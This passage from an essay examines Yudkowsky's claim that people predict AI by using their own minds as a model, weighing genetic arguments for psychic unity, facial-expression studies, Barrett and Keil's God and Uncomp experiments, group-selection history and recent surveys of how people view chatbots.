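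The mechanism premise is therefore reasonable if it means that people often predict others partly by using their own minds. The experiments don't support the stronger version in Yudkowsky's texts, that a person can make sense of another only by configuring their own brain. People also use beliefs about human nature, and some of those beliefs, like the husband's, aren't true even of the person who holds them.

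## What psychic unity contributes

Yudkowsky thinks people predict each other fairly well because all humans share the same complex psychological machinery. If human minds differed as much as human languages do, people would predict each other badly, whether by simulation or by theory. Yudkowsky supports the unity premise, the claim that all humans share this machinery, with an argument from genetics.

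### One in a million

The argument is about complex adaptations, evolved traits that need many genes working together. Suppose one of them needs six genes, and a tenth of the population has each gene, independently of the others. The share with all six is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Yudkowsky used these numbers in his Terasem article and again in a June 2008 blog post, *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*. In the draft of his chapter on AI risk, he used ten genes that each occur in half the population, so one organism in 1,024 has all ten.

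If a trait needs n genes and a fraction p of the population has each one, then a fraction pⁿ has the working trait. This fraction falls quickly as n grows. With ten genes at 90 percent each, only about 35 percent of people have the trait. With a hundred genes, only about 37 percent have it, even if each gene is at 99 percent.

The same arithmetic keeps rare genes from spreading. Of the people who carry any one of the six genes in the first example, only one in 100,000 also carries the other five. The gene does nothing for everyone else, so natural selection hardly favours it. Yudkowsky compares such a gene to a fur coat, which is an advantage only where the weather is reliably cold. A gene's environment includes the other genes in the population, so a gene that depends on others is an advantage only where those others are reliably present.

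Complex traits therefore have to evolve one gene at a time. Gene A is useful by itself and spreads to nearly everyone. Gene B, which depends on A, then has a reliable advantage and spreads too, followed by C, which depends on both. After that, A can hardly change, because a mutation that would improve A alone will probably break B and C. By the time the trait is complex, everyone has it except a few people in whom a mutation has disabled it.

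Single genes still vary, and Yudkowsky calls this variation a "thin froth" on top of a deep pool of universality. One bird may have smoother feathers than another, but both have wings. He concludes that there can't be any X-Men, since a mutant who threw lightning bolts would need organs to produce electricity, protection against it and brain circuits to aim it, all at once. He also concludes that Einstein must have had very nearly the same brain design as a village idiot.

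### Stomachs and short fuses

Yudkowsky credits the argument to Tooby and Cosmides, who developed it for personality psychologists. These psychologists study how people differ, and might well ask how human nature can be universal when each person's genes are unique. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, illustrate part of their answer with sex differences. Suppose only women had the genes for building female organs and only men had those for male organs. A child gets a random half of each parent's genes, so it would end up with parts of each system and a complete set of neither. In reality, both sexes carry the genes for both systems, and a gene on the Y chromosome determines which set becomes active but doesn't contain the plans for either.

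Tooby and Cosmides argue that the same must be true of personality. If there were a type of person whose behavior was a complex adaptation in its own right, everybody would have to carry the genes for it, and something simple would have to switch them on. The switch could be a gene, but they think a cue from the environment would usually work better, because people could then be aggressive where others punish passivity and peaceful where others punish aggression.

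They think most inherited differences between people are differences of degree rather than adaptations. Everyone has a stomach, but stomachs vary in size, shape and acidity. Similarly, all humans may have the same mechanism for aggression, while some inherit a lower threshold for it, which the paper calls a "shorter fuse".

Tooby and Cosmides suspect that many of these differences are a side effect of disease. Parasites adapt to the most common proteins in a population, so unusual proteins are an advantage. They imagine three houses with the same floor plan, built of wood, brick and stone. Termites that eat the wooden house can't eat the other two, but a person will find the kitchen in the same place in all three. Since the brain is built from these varying proteins, people end up with slightly different memories, tastes and tempers. The paper compares this variation to the differences among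 identical people who each had 10,000 microscopic lesions placed at random in their brains.

Behavior geneticists have shown that many differences in personality are partly heritable, which is compatible with a universal human nature. Heritability measures how far differences between people come from differences in their genes. Nearly everyone is born with two legs, so the number of legs has a heritability of zero, even though it depends on genes. Similarly, people can have heritable differences in temper and still all have the same machinery for anger.

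In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, Tooby and Cosmides (1992) describe psychic unity as the principle that infants everywhere have the same evolved psychology and potential. The social scientists they criticize accept this principle too but credit infants with very little structure, so people who agree on psychic unity can still disagree completely about how much structure is shared. Tooby and Cosmides also distinguish a person's innate psychology, the shared mechanisms and the programs that build them, from their manifest psychology, which is how their mind turns out after those mechanisms have responded to that person's particular life.

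This makes the premise weaker than it sounds in Yudkowsky's posts. Anna is trying to predict Frank, a grown man. If they had the same innate psychology, D_self and D_target developed from the same starting point but may have since diverged.

### What a shared nature explains

Yudkowsky uses psychic unity to explain how people could have evolved to use their own brains as models of other people's. If our ancestors' brains had worked very differently from one another, anyone who used their own brain to predict others would have predicted badly, and natural selection wouldn't have favoured the habit.

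But an inborn theory of minds would have needed the same conditions. Natural selection takes many generations to build knowledge into a brain, so it can only build in what stays true across people and generations. If anything, Tooby and Cosmides are closer to this view. They expect the mind to contain many specialised devices for the problems our ancestors kept facing, and in 1995 they wrote the foreword to *Mindblindness*, in which Baron-Cohen defends an inborn device for reading minds.

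Unity also explains why the method works between people today. In simulation terms, D_self is close to D_target. But a law such as "people who narrowly miss what they wanted are more upset" also depends on people being alike, since it would otherwise be true of some and false of others. A girl who has learned from her brothers what angry people do can apply this to strangers only because strangers get angry in much the same way. If they didn't, she would need a new theory for each person she met.

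Finally, Yudkowsky thinks psychic unity explains why people overlook what they have in common. He writes in the Terasem article that nobody checking into a hotel asks whether the room will have air. The anthropologist Donald Brown listed more than two hundred traits found in every known culture, including tickling, mourning, personal names and a preference for sweet food. An anthropologist visiting a newly discovered tribe wouldn't bother to report that its members tell each other stories.

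This explanation doesn't depend on simulation either. People who apply a tacit theory of minds will also fail to notice an assumption in it that has never led them to a wrong prediction. The shared trait doesn't have to be genetic. For example, people who have only ever heard one accent tend to think they don't have an accent.

A shared human nature therefore helps both sides equally and makes the dispute between them harder to settle. If people are all alike, those who consult their own minds will give the same answers as those who apply a correct theory of minds. The two methods give different answers only when the person making the prediction is unusual, which is why psychologists learn so much from people who have never felt pain. The more alike people are, the less their everyday success at predicting each other counts as evidence for the mechanism premise.

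### Can complex machinery vary?

A commenter on *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* raised one of the best objections to the genetic argument. Yudkowsky had written that gene A must become nearly universal before there is much selection for a gene B that depends on it. The commenter replied that B can spread when only 20 percent of the population has A, provided B does no harm without it. B then helps a fifth of the people who carry it, so its average advantage is a fifth of what it would be if everyone had A.

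The commenter is right. Suppose B would give its carriers a 5 percent advantage if everyone had A. If only 20 percent have A, the advantage falls to 1 percent. As a rule of thumb, a new mutation's chance of spreading rather than dying out by accident is about twice its advantage, so B's chance falls from 10 percent to 2 percent. Those are poor odds, but the mutation can arise many times.

Still, the objection only slightly weakens Yudkowsky's conclusion. As B becomes more common, A becomes more useful, because more of the people who have A also have B. Selection therefore makes both genes more common until nearly everyone has them. A complex trait may be incomplete in much of the population while it is still evolving, but it shouldn't stay that way unless something stops A from spreading.

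Frequency-dependent selection can do that. It happens when a gene is advantageous while rare and becomes less so as it spreads. For example, predators learn to look for the most common colour of their prey, so animals with rare colours survive better, and the population keeps several colours. Biologists have applied the same reasoning to behaviour. "Hawks", who escalate fights, do well among "doves", who back down, but badly among other hawks, and a population can settle at a stable mixture of the two. Another commenter suggested that human personalities are like this, with rare types "playing games" against each other.

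When the first commenter offered blood types and sickle-cell anaemia as examples of this kind of selection, someone replied that these involve single genes and so belong to Yudkowsky's froth. The reply is right about the genetics. Even if frequency-dependent selection kept each of six necessary genes at 20 percent, only about one person in 15,600 would have all six. But the reply is less reassuring about psychology, because a single gene can switch on a large program or change how easily it starts. Human hawks and doves could share every complex adaptation and still react to an insult in opposite ways.

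Yudkowsky allows only one exception to psychic unity. He thinks men and women may differ emotionally where selection has pulled the sexes in opposite directions, since neither sex can replace the other. Tooby and Cosmides are less strict. They think genetic switches for personality are probably rare but can't be ruled out, and they expect environmental cues to produce lasting differences within each sex.

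The arithmetic also assumes that people inherit the genes independently. Genes close together on a chromosome tend to be inherited together, and if all six were, they would behave almost like a single gene. In a footnote, Tooby and Cosmides accept that this can happen with a few genes, but say that nobody has observed even twenty interacting genes linked this way.

In 2016, two research groups reported something close to this in the ruff, a wading bird. Its three kinds of male differ in a stretch of about 125 genes that a flipped piece of chromosome holds together. Some males defend a patch of the courtship ground, others stay near the defenders, and a few look like females and mate by stealth. So Yudkowsky was wrong to say that complex machinery is "necessarily" universal in a sexually reproducing species, although nobody has found a comparable block of genes behind human personality.

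The exception for traits that a mutation has knocked out may also affect more people than it seems to. A commenter mentioned that perhaps 2 percent of people have trouble recognising faces, which had gone unnoticed because they find ways around the problem and don't talk about it. If there were fifty such abilities, each missing independently in 2 percent of people, about 64 percent of people would lack at least one. Nobody knows how many there are, but each ability could be nearly universal even if hardly anyone has all of them.

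### Collies and basset hounds

Sotala's (2010) LessWrong post, *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind*, presented a different challenge. It summarises a book by Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending, who agree that humans have probably not had time to evolve new complex adaptations in the roughly 50,000 years since they began to leave their ancestral environment. But they argue that small genetic changes can spread much faster and have large effects.

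Their clearest human example of rapid evolution is the ability to digest milk in adulthood. Skeletons show that 7,000 to 8,000 years ago nobody in central and northern Europe had the gene for it, and today about 80 percent of people there do. Complex adaptations that are a burden and no longer useful can also disappear much faster than they evolve. Fish that live in dark caves, for example, lose their sight within a few thousand years at most.

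The post's evidence for psychological change comes mainly from animals. A Russian scientist bred tame foxes in only forty years. Most modern dog breeds are no more than a couple of centuries old, yet they differ widely in how easily they can be trained. A border collie learns a new command after about five repetitions and then obeys it 95 percent of the time, while a basset hound needs 80 to 100 repetitions and obeys 25 percent of the time.

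Dog breeders decide which animals mate. This is much harsher selection than most humans have ever faced, so the dogs show what is possible without showing that it has happened to people. The book also makes far more speculative claims about the intelligence of particular human groups, but Sotala's general point doesn't need them.

None of this contradicts the unity premise, because two minds can have all the same parts and still differ greatly in the respect someone is trying to predict. A collie and a basset hound share practically all their complex machinery, including whatever lets a dog learn commands, but an owner who expected the basset to learn as fast as the collie would be wrong by a factor of nearly twenty.

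The readers who discussed Sotala's post found a human example in autism. One described a teacher who made fun of a pupil for stressing the second syllable of "Protestant". The boy had only seen the word in a book, but the teacher couldn't imagine anyone making the mistake. Another reader answered that technically minded people sneer in the same way at those who can't follow "completely obvious things about computers". The second reader took this as a sign of psychological unity, because everyone assumes that what comes easily to them should come easily to others, while the first took it as a sign of diversity, because different things come easily to different people. Both were right, which is awkward for empathic inference because people share the habit of generalising from themselves but not all the abilities they generalise from.

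### Smiles and gasps

Apart from the genetics, Yudkowsky's main evidence for psychic unity is facial expressions. He writes that people in every known culture feel joy, sadness, fear, disgust, anger and surprise, and show them with the same faces. In 2008 he called this a "startling confirmation of evolutionary biology", because there is no obvious reason a frightened face has to look the way it does. He concludes that people everywhere make the same faces because they inherited the same complex wiring.

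The best-known support for this comes from a 1971 study by Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen of the Fore, a people of Papua New Guinea who had had little contact with outsiders. Ekman and Friesen told each participant a short story, such as one about somebody whose child has died, and asked which of a few photographs showed the face of the person in the story. The Fore mostly chose the expected face, but adults did not reliably tell fear from surprise. Critics have pointed out that people agree much more easily when they choose from a few photographs than when they describe a face in their own words.

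Carlos Crivelli and colleagues reported a more serious problem in 2016. They worked in the Trobriand Islands, also in Papua New Guinea, with researchers who spoke the local language. Adolescents there saw the wide-eyed, gasping face that Western participants call fear and consistently matched it with anger and threat. When asked which face was threatening, they chose the gasping one, whereas Spanish adolescents chose the scowling one.

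In 2019, Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues reviewed the research on six emotions, including anger, fear and happiness. One of her co-authors was Ralph Adolphs, who had studied SM. They concluded that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but that angry people often don't scowl and people also scowl for other reasons. They found still less agreement in studies of small, remote societies.

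More recent evidence gives Yudkowsky somewhat more support. In 2021, Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and colleagues used a neural network to look for 16 kinds of facial expression in six million videos from 144 countries. They found that particular expressions tended to occur in particular situations, such as weddings or fireworks, and that about 70 percent of this pattern was the same across 12 regions of the world. But the network learned from labels supplied by English-speaking raters in India. The study therefore shows in which situations people make certain faces, as those raters would classify them, but not what the faces mean to the people who make them.

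On this evidence, people in different cultures use their faces in broadly similar ways, but Yudkowsky's claim that they show the same emotions with the same expressions is too strong. Dropping that claim weakens the unity premise less than one might expect. The gene arithmetic doesn't establish which traits are complex adaptations, so emotions could be universal even if people partly learn how to show them. But finding a trait in every culture doesn't prove that it is inborn. It may be on Brown's list because people everywhere have faced the same problem and solved it in the same way.

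The disagreement about faces matters more for the first step in a prediction, which is identifying what the other person feels. Suppose a Trobriand man gasps at a Spanish visitor and means it as a threat, as the adolescents in Crivelli's study would have read it. The visitor imagines being frightened and expects the man to back away. He is mistaken because he started from the wrong feeling, not because the two men get from feelings to actions differently. He could correct this with a small piece of theory about what the face means in the Trobriand Islands.

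### Alike in the respects that matter

Yudkowsky usually mentions the unity premise and the similarity condition together, which makes them easy to confuse. The unity premise is about which machinery all humans have. The similarity condition requires the predictor and the target to work alike, but only in the respects that affect the particular prediction.

The function D from the earlier sections can show the difference. Suppose that everyone has the same D, but that it has adjustable settings, θ, such as the threshold at which a person loses their temper. Then:

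Prediction: D(b, d; θ_self)

What the target decides: D(b, d; θ_target)

If Tooby and Cosmides are right, all humans share D and differ in θ. Anna can still predict that Frank will go into the café, because given his thirst and beliefs, almost any normal settings of θ lead to the same decision. But if somebody insults Frank there, his response may depend on his temper. If he angers more easily than Anna does, she may get his beliefs and desires exactly right and still be surprised when he throws a punch.

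She can allow for this if she knows that Frank is quick to anger. But she can't find that out by consulting her own brain. She must have seen him lose his temper, or heard about it from someone else.

Shared machinery also does little to help a predictor who has never used it. Tooby and Cosmides describe a hypothetical mechanism for sexual jealousy that every normal adult has, but that only suspicion of a partner's infidelity switches on. Someone who has never had such a suspicion has never felt this jealousy. On Yudkowsky's account, that person should have trouble predicting a jealous husband by empathic inference, even though the unity premise is true of them both.

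People can also be alike for reasons other than universal machinery. A Londoner can predict that another Londoner will stand on the right of an escalator by noticing what she would do herself. Her prediction is reliable because both learned the same rule, which isn't inherited and which a visitor may not follow. Training might in principle make a machine resemble people in some respects too, but we would have to study the machine rather than human genes to find out whether it does.

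If human minds vary more than Yudkowsky thought, people should trust empathic inference about each other less. They can probably still use it to predict that a thirsty person will go into a café, but not to predict how angry or jealous someone will get, or to understand anyone whose mind works unusually. They will need to know more about the particular person and about how people differ.

This doesn't make empathic inference any safer for predicting an AI. The arithmetic about genes explains why humans resemble each other, but it gives no reason to expect anything else to resemble them. It doesn't apply to designed things because, as Tooby and Cosmides note, an engineer who makes a major change to a car or computer can change all the other parts to match at the same time. The case against using one's own brain to predict an AI depends on the similarity condition and on how the AI works. If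 Anna's brain is an unreliable guide even to Frank, who has nearly all the same genes, she has no better reason to trust it about a machine.

Greater human diversity would, however, weaken Yudkowsky's explanation of why the mistake is so hard to notice. He says people forget their shared machinery because they never meet anyone without it. If they were surrounded by people whose minds worked differently, they would have had many chances to learn when their own brains were a bad guide, though the teacher who laughed at his pupil apparently missed one.

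## How the habit reaches machines

When people use their own brains to predict a stranger, the stranger at least has the same kind of brain. The overextension premise holds that people also predict machines this way, without noticing and even when it contradicts their stated beliefs. Yudkowsky supports the premise with one experiment and two stories, one about biologists and the other about a magazine cover.

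### God and Uncomp

Barrett and Keil (1996), in *Conceptualizing a Nonnatural Entity*, studied whether people think of God the way they say they do. Their participants were students, some from several religions and some with no religion. On a questionnaire, 17 out of 18 agreed that God knows everything, can read minds and can do several mental activities at once, and nobody said that God is in one place at a time.

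The students also listened to eight short stories. In one, a boy is swimming in a river when his leg gets caught between two rocks, and he prays. God is answering another prayer in another part of the world, but before long God pushes one of the rocks and the boy gets free. After each story, the students had about two seconds per item to say whether the information had been in the story. One item was that God had just finished answering another prayer when God helped the boy. The story doesn't say so, and a God who can do several things at once wouldn't have needed to finish answering the other prayer first.

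The test had 44 items about ordinary facts and 22 "God items" like this one, for which the right answer was always no. The students got 86.2% of the ordinary items right but only 38.8% of the God items, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. Poor memory doesn't explain this, because students who did well on the ordinary items did hardly any better than the others on the God items.

Another 15 students heard the stories with God replaced by Uncomp, a supercomputer in the year 4093. Uncomp consists of microscopic disks that cover every square centimetre of the earth. It has no central processor, its disks never move, and it can do many things in many places at once. The students took a quiz on this description, and all but one got every answer right. They then got 81.5% of the ordinary items right but only 49.1% of the items about Uncomp, and some remembered Uncomp moving.

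Yudkowsky describes this result as people picturing an AI as human against their conscious beliefs. That slightly overstates it, since the students had only learned a description of an imaginary computer. But many of them didn't use the description even though they had understood it.

In a second study, Barrett and Keil gave 81 students printed copies of the stories and as much time as they wanted. One group read about Mog, Beebo and Swek, invented beings from another dimension, and could refer back to a description of them. The table gives each group's accuracy on the God items as a percentage of its accuracy on the ordinary items.

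| Main character | Preparation | Adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mog, Beebo and Swek | Description of their specific powers | 92.5% |
| God | Survey about the same powers | 76.6% |
| God | None | 62.2% |
| God | Instruction to think of God as "radically different from a human" | 55.9% |
| Superman | None | 46.1% |

Students still made the errors with the text in front of them, so the errors didn't all come from faulty memory. They made almost none about Mog and his friends, so the stories alone didn't cause them. Telling students that God is radically different from a human did not reduce the errors. This supports the commenter on *Humans in Funny Suits* who said that "don't assume aliens are like you" is weak advice unless it comes with details. People can apparently resist the habit if they have time and know exactly which human limits to leave out.

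In a third study, 13 new students retold four of the stories. Half of the 52 retellings added human limitations without prompting, as in "The noise was so loud God couldn't hear the birds". A later review by Heiphetz and Lane (2016) found the same broad pattern in other research. Adults distinguish God's mind from human minds in explicit answers, but much less in implicit responses.

### What the students' errors leave open

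Barrett and Keil suggest that people have two concepts of God, one for theology and one for following a story. They also mention the possibility that some people have only the humanlike concept and cover it with theological vocabulary. On either view, people can know that a mind is unusual and still not imagine it that way. The experiment supports this part of the overextension premise best.

The Uncomp study provides almost no evidence about motives. Its items tested whether students gave God or the computer Uncomp a location, a limited attention span and senses that noise could overwhelm. A student who thought Uncomp meant well would have been right, because it was described as a machine the United Nations had built to do good and given programs for ethics and emotions. To show that people attribute human motives to AI, Yudkowsky needs evidence about motives such as revenge or ambition.

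The experiment also doesn't show how the students came to make their errors, because it wasn't designed to separate the possible explanations. In another story, God is helping an angel with a crossword puzzle when a lost woman prays for help, and students tended to assume that God put down the crossword. Perhaps they imagined being God, and found that they couldn't do a crossword while guiding someone out of a forest. Or they may have a general belief that anyone with a mind does one thing at a time. Barrett and Keil mostly discuss the second kind of explanation. They suggest that people use a folk psychology in which the mind has a single window of attention, and an intuitive physics in which everything is in one place. They also consider reasoning by analogy with humans, and the anthropologist Stewart Guthrie's theory that people treat anything ambiguous as human until they have evidence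 against it.

### Foxes, beetles and hens

Yudkowsky's favourite example of the mistake outside AI comes from biology. Before 1966, some biologists believed that predators limit their own breeding to avoid running out of prey. According to the draft, early biologists predicted evolution by putting themselves "in evolution's shoes".

*Levels of Selection* (Sinervo, 1997) sets out Vero Wynne-Edwards's argument that groups whose members breed without limit use up their food and die out, while groups whose members hold back survive. The standard objection is that cheats will ruin a restrained group. A fox that has as many cubs as possible will leave more descendants than its neighbours, and its cubs will eat the rabbits that the others spared.

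In *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, a blog post from 2007, Yudkowsky gives the condition under which restraint can spread anyway:

C/B < F_ST

C is what the fox loses by restraint, B is what its neighbours gain, and F_ST measures how closely related neighbours are on average. He cites a simulation in which altruism lowers an animal's fitness by 3%, and all-altruist groups are twice as fit as all-selfish ones. Altruists and selfish animals coexist in groups of 25, but the selfish ones take over in groups of 50. Restraint is therefore possible in principle but unlikely in foxes.

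Wade (1976), in *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium*, selected whole populations of flour beetles for having many adults or few. According to *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*, after nine rounds the groups selected for large size averaged 178 beetles, and those selected for small size only 20. Yudkowsky reports that adults in the groups selected for small size ate eggs and larvae, especially female larvae, instead of restraining their breeding. He thinks cannibalism never occurred to the biologists because no human would propose it as a solution to overcrowding.

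In Wade's own results, fertility, developmental time and body weight changed as well as cannibalism, and he thought these changes together explained only part of the difference between the groups. He also selected directly for population size, whereas Wynne-Edwards expected natural selection to favour groups that didn't exhaust their food.

Group selection doesn't always produce something ugly, either. Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, written by a defender of the idea, describes an experiment in which William Muir bred hens for egg production. When he bred from the best layer in each cage, the hens were vicious and laid fewer eggs after six generations. When he bred from every hen in the best cages, they became peaceful and laid 160% more eggs. In *Multilevel selection*, Goodnight (2005) lists about a dozen laboratory studies of group selection, all of which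 produced a significant response. But he calls Wynne-Edwards's explanation of how populations regulate themselves a dismal failure.

The biologists were wrong about predators, but the beetle results don't show why. Wynne-Edwards proposed that groups die out at different rates, which does happen, but he overestimated how much effect this would have. He didn't treat evolution as a mind with intentions. A commenter under the 2007 post suggested that the idea of limited breeding might have come from ordinary observation, because lions and elephants have few young at a time.

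Yudkowsky's explanation in that post doesn't involve simulation. He says the biologists began with a picture of nature they found beautiful and then looked for a reason evolution would produce it. This is wishful thinking, and people can be wishful about the weather without imagining that it has a mind. *Anthropomorphic Optimism* imagines a biologist who says outright that evolution will restrain predators because "that's how I'd do it", but gives no evidence that any real biologist thought this. The example also doesn't fit the overextension premise very well, since that premise is about things people take to be minds.

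### The alien on the magazine cover

Old science-fiction magazine covers sometimes showed a monstrous alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. Yudkowsky asks why an artist would expect a giant insect to desire a human woman. He thinks the artist found the woman sexy and took this to be a fact about her, probably without reasoning that all minds are alike or asking what the insect would find attractive.

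He calls this the mind projection fallacy, the probability theorist E. T. Jaynes's term for mistaking something about your own state of mind for a property of the thing you are thinking about. Someone who calls a phenomenon mysterious can make the same mistake, because the mystery is only their own lack of understanding.

If this is what happened, the artist didn't simulate anything, because empathic inference needs another mind to imitate and he wasn't thinking about one. He could have made the same mistake even if he normally predicted people by theory. The cover therefore doesn't support the claim that people use their own brains to predict aliens or machines, although Yudkowsky introduces the cover soon after making that claim.

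The two errors also need different corrections. If the artist never considered what the insect wants, someone can ask him, and he may see the problem at once. A person who has simulated the insect has already considered the question and got a human answer. Yudkowsky imagines an artist who, when challenged, replies that advanced aliens would notice how soft human skin is and re-engineer themselves to like it. Yudkowsky calls this a rationalization, and says that if self-brain-query produced the original image, anthropomorphism is the underlying cause of the belief. He makes this claim conditional because he has just described another way the artist could have arrived at the image.

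People can make the artist's mistake about AI too. Suppose someone thinks cruelty is simply bad, and expects any sufficiently intelligent machine to notice this, as it would notice that seven is prime. This person hasn't imagined being the machine, so warning them that their brain is a poor model of one won't help. They need to consider whether a machine that understood what humans mean by "bad" would have to care.

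Gordon might deny that the two errors are so different. An artist who thinks the alien carries off the woman because she is attractive explains an action by a fact about the world, much as people do when they explain why a woman steps around a puddle. Gordon could therefore count the cover as simulation without adjustments. Yudkowsky can't easily say this, because in his version the predictor deliberately or unconsciously imitates the other mind. The artist may also have had no views on alien desire and drawn the scene because such covers sold magazines.

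### Three explanations of anthropomorphism

In *When Anthropomorphism Became Stupid*, Yudkowsky explains how a hunter-gatherer might conclude that a river is angry. His muscles move when he wants them to, and the river also moves, so perhaps it has a will of its own. When it floods the tribe's meeting place, he infers anger, as he would if somebody had punched him. He is reasoning by analogy from his own will, which doesn't require him to imagine being a river.

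If people instead understand non-humans by self-simulation, they should attribute to a machine whatever they would want in its place. A vengeful person should be more likely to expect a vengeful machine than someone who rarely holds a grudge. Their expectations should vary with their own character, even if they all have the same opinions about human nature.

If people instead applied a folk theory of persons outside its range, they would expect the machine to be like their idea of a person, even where they themselves don't fit that idea. The husbands and wives who wrongly expected each other to dodge the blame for problems in their marriage had a theory like this. Someone who is modest but thinks most people want power might expect an AI to want power. Barlev (2019) describes a related suggestion that people first form ideas of gods by borrowing the concept of a person, which grows out of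 knowledge already present in infancy.

The best-known psychological theory of anthropomorphism includes elements of both explanations. In 2007, Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed that anthropomorphism depends on three factors. The first is what we know. We learn about humans early and in detail, so we use that knowledge to reason about less familiar things unless we have better information. The second is the need to understand and predict what something will do, and the third is the need for company.

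The knowledge in the first factor covers both oneself and humans in general. Epley and his colleagues treat both as a starting point for inference, which makes their theory closer to the hunter's reasoning about the river than to offline simulation. Someone who knows they hate waiting might infer that a robot hates waiting too, without running their own decision process on the robot's situation. The theory is compatible with simulation but doesn't depend on it.

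The two motives help explain why people anthropomorphise more at some times than at others. In 2008, Epley and colleagues found that lonelier people were more likely to attribute humanlike mental states to gadgets, including an alarm clock that rolls away to make its owner get up. Yudkowsky says little about such differences. He could reply that loneliness affects how often people imagine themselves in a gadget's place, but that doing so is still simulation.

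### What people attribute to chatbots

Uncomp was imaginary, but hundreds of millions of people now talk to chatbots. Surveys of what these people think they are talking to give quite different results, partly because the questions differ.

Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues (2025) reported that in 2023 one in five American adults believed that some existing AI systems were sentient. When Noemi Dreksler and colleagues (2025) asked for probabilities, the median member of the American public gave a 5% chance that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by 2024, and the median AI researcher gave 1%. The figures are compatible because a fifth of the public can be convinced while the median person remains doubtful.

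Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) used a less direct method. Over 12 months, they asked Americans for metaphors describing AI, collected more than 12,000 responses, and scored how humanlike the metaphors were. That score rose by 34% during the study, and a score for warmth rose by 41%. This method is closer to what Barrett and Keil did with their stories, because someone can call AI a helpful friend without having a considered view about its mind. But the study measured how people describe AI in general, and people can use a metaphor without making a prediction.

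Other studies suggest what leads people to see a chatbot as humanlike. In experiments by Robin Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2025), 3,500 people in ten countries chatted freely with an AI system. When judging how human it was, they paid more attention to the flow of the conversation and whether it understood their point of view than to whether it might be conscious. Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano (2025) had some of their 183 participants talk to a companion chatbot for ten minutes a day over three weeks. Participants with a stronger desire for social connection anthropomorphised it more, as the three-factor theory predicts.

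People also don't attribute a complete human mind to these systems. Clara Colombatto and colleagues (2025) had 410 people rate the mental capacities of a language model and then gave them its advice on a series of decisions. People who thought the model more intelligent followed its advice more, while those who attributed more feeling and experience to it followed its advice slightly less, if anything. So people treat intelligence and feeling as separate things that a machine may or may not have. Someone who used their own brain to simulate the machine would attribute both to it, unless they knew enough about machines to leave one out.

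This makes the chatbot evidence quite different from the Uncomp result. Barrett and Keil's students attributed human limits despite their stated beliefs, whereas someone who says in a survey that ChatGPT has feelings is stating a belief. Such beliefs may be mistaken, which the next section discusses, but if people reach them by talking to a machine and thinking about how it answers, they aren't examples of an unnoticed habit.

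### Whose motives are they?

A game studied by Darija Barak and Miguel Costa-Gomes (2025) comes closer to measuring the motives people expect of a machine. Each player picks a number, and whoever is closest to a certain fraction of the average wins money. If players are perfectly rational and expect the same of the others, they should all pick zero. Participants picked lower numbers against language models than against people, and more of them picked zero. Those who picked zero explained that they expected the models to reason well and, more surprisingly, to be cooperative.

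A player who used the same unadjusted simulation for every opponent would make the same prediction about a person and a language model. These players evidently used beliefs, correct or not, about how the models differ from people. They could still have been simulating an unusually logical and friendly person, so the experiment doesn't exclude a hybrid of simulation and belief. But the result is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's 2001 claim that people's instincts about minds have no built-in limits, unless learned beliefs can override those instincts fairly easily.

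None of these chatbot studies compares the motives that people attribute to the machine with their own. Epley and colleagues made a similar comparison for God in 2009, and found that believers' own opinions on controversial issues matched the opinions they attributed to God more closely than those they attributed to other people. When the researchers shifted participants' opinions, for example by having them give a speech about the death penalty, the participants' estimates of God's opinion shifted too.

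That looks like people using themselves as a model, but a theory about God could also explain it. If you believe that God knows everything, you will expect God to agree with whatever you think is true, and you don't have to imagine being God to reach that conclusion. In addition, the study measured opinions, and people can project their opinions onto someone else without using their own decision process to predict what that person will do.

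Chatbots would make a cleaner test, since few people think a chatbot knows everything. Researchers could ask participants what they would do if someone insulted them or tried to replace them, what they think most people would do, and what they expect an AI to do. The most useful answers would come from participants who think they differ from most people, such as a forgiving person who thinks most people seek revenge. If this person expects the AI to forgive, they are probably using themselves as the model, but if they expect revenge, they are probably applying a theory about people. They might also expect forgiveness because they have heard that companies train chatbots to be polite, so researchers would need to ask what participants know about the machine.

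## Whether AI trained on human writing is different enough

Someone who expects a chatbot to forgive an insult may well be right, however they arrived at that expectation, depending on how the chatbot works. Yudkowsky was writing about AI in general when he put forward the difference premise, which holds that an AI need not share the human machinery. Today's language models learned from vast amounts of human writing, so they might resemble people in ways that an arbitrary AI wouldn't.

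### The space of possible minds

Yudkowsky supports the premise with his map of possible minds, on which all of humanity fits inside a tiny circle. He adds that two AI designs might have less in common than you have with a petunia. Someone who knows only that something is an AI therefore knows very little about how it works and has no good reason to use their own brain as a model of it.

This shows that an AI need not be humanlike. Humanlike minds are a tiny fraction of possible minds, but that would make a humanlike AI very unlikely only if developers picked a mind at random. A particular way of building AI could still be almost certain to produce a humanlike mind, just as nearly all possible strings of letters are gibberish but nearly all the books in a library are not. Estimating that probability requires looking at how developers build the AI.

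One of Yudkowsky's own examples from biology illustrates this. Homeotic genes control how an embryo's body develops, and many of them are the same in humans and fruit flies. Both species inherited these genes from a common ancestor, and so many other genes came to depend on them that they could no longer change, though there may be countless other ways to build an animal. An AI shares no ancestor with us, but things can also become alike through learning, as the two Londoners on the escalator did.

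Yudkowsky's map is therefore a good reason to distrust human analogy only when people know nothing else about the AI. People who know that it learned from human text have further evidence, and they need to decide how much weight to give that evidence.

Yudkowsky's draft mentions the technique behind today's models. Some early researchers believed that a layered neural network would be "intelligent" if they trained it by backpropagation, which adjusts the network's connections to reduce its errors. Yudkowsky compared their optimism to alchemy. Developers now train language models this way, so the optimists had a point. But he was objecting to expectations that weren't based on real understanding, and that objection is still partly fair. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published research on their inner workings in 2025 and wrote that it doesn't understand how they do most of what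 they do.

### Characters learned from text

Developers first train a language model to predict how a piece of text continues. In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic give the example of a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to keep track of what Linda believes and what David wants, much as an observer does with Maxi and his chocolate. Marks and his co-authors think models learn in this way to simulate a huge range of characters, which the paper calls personas.

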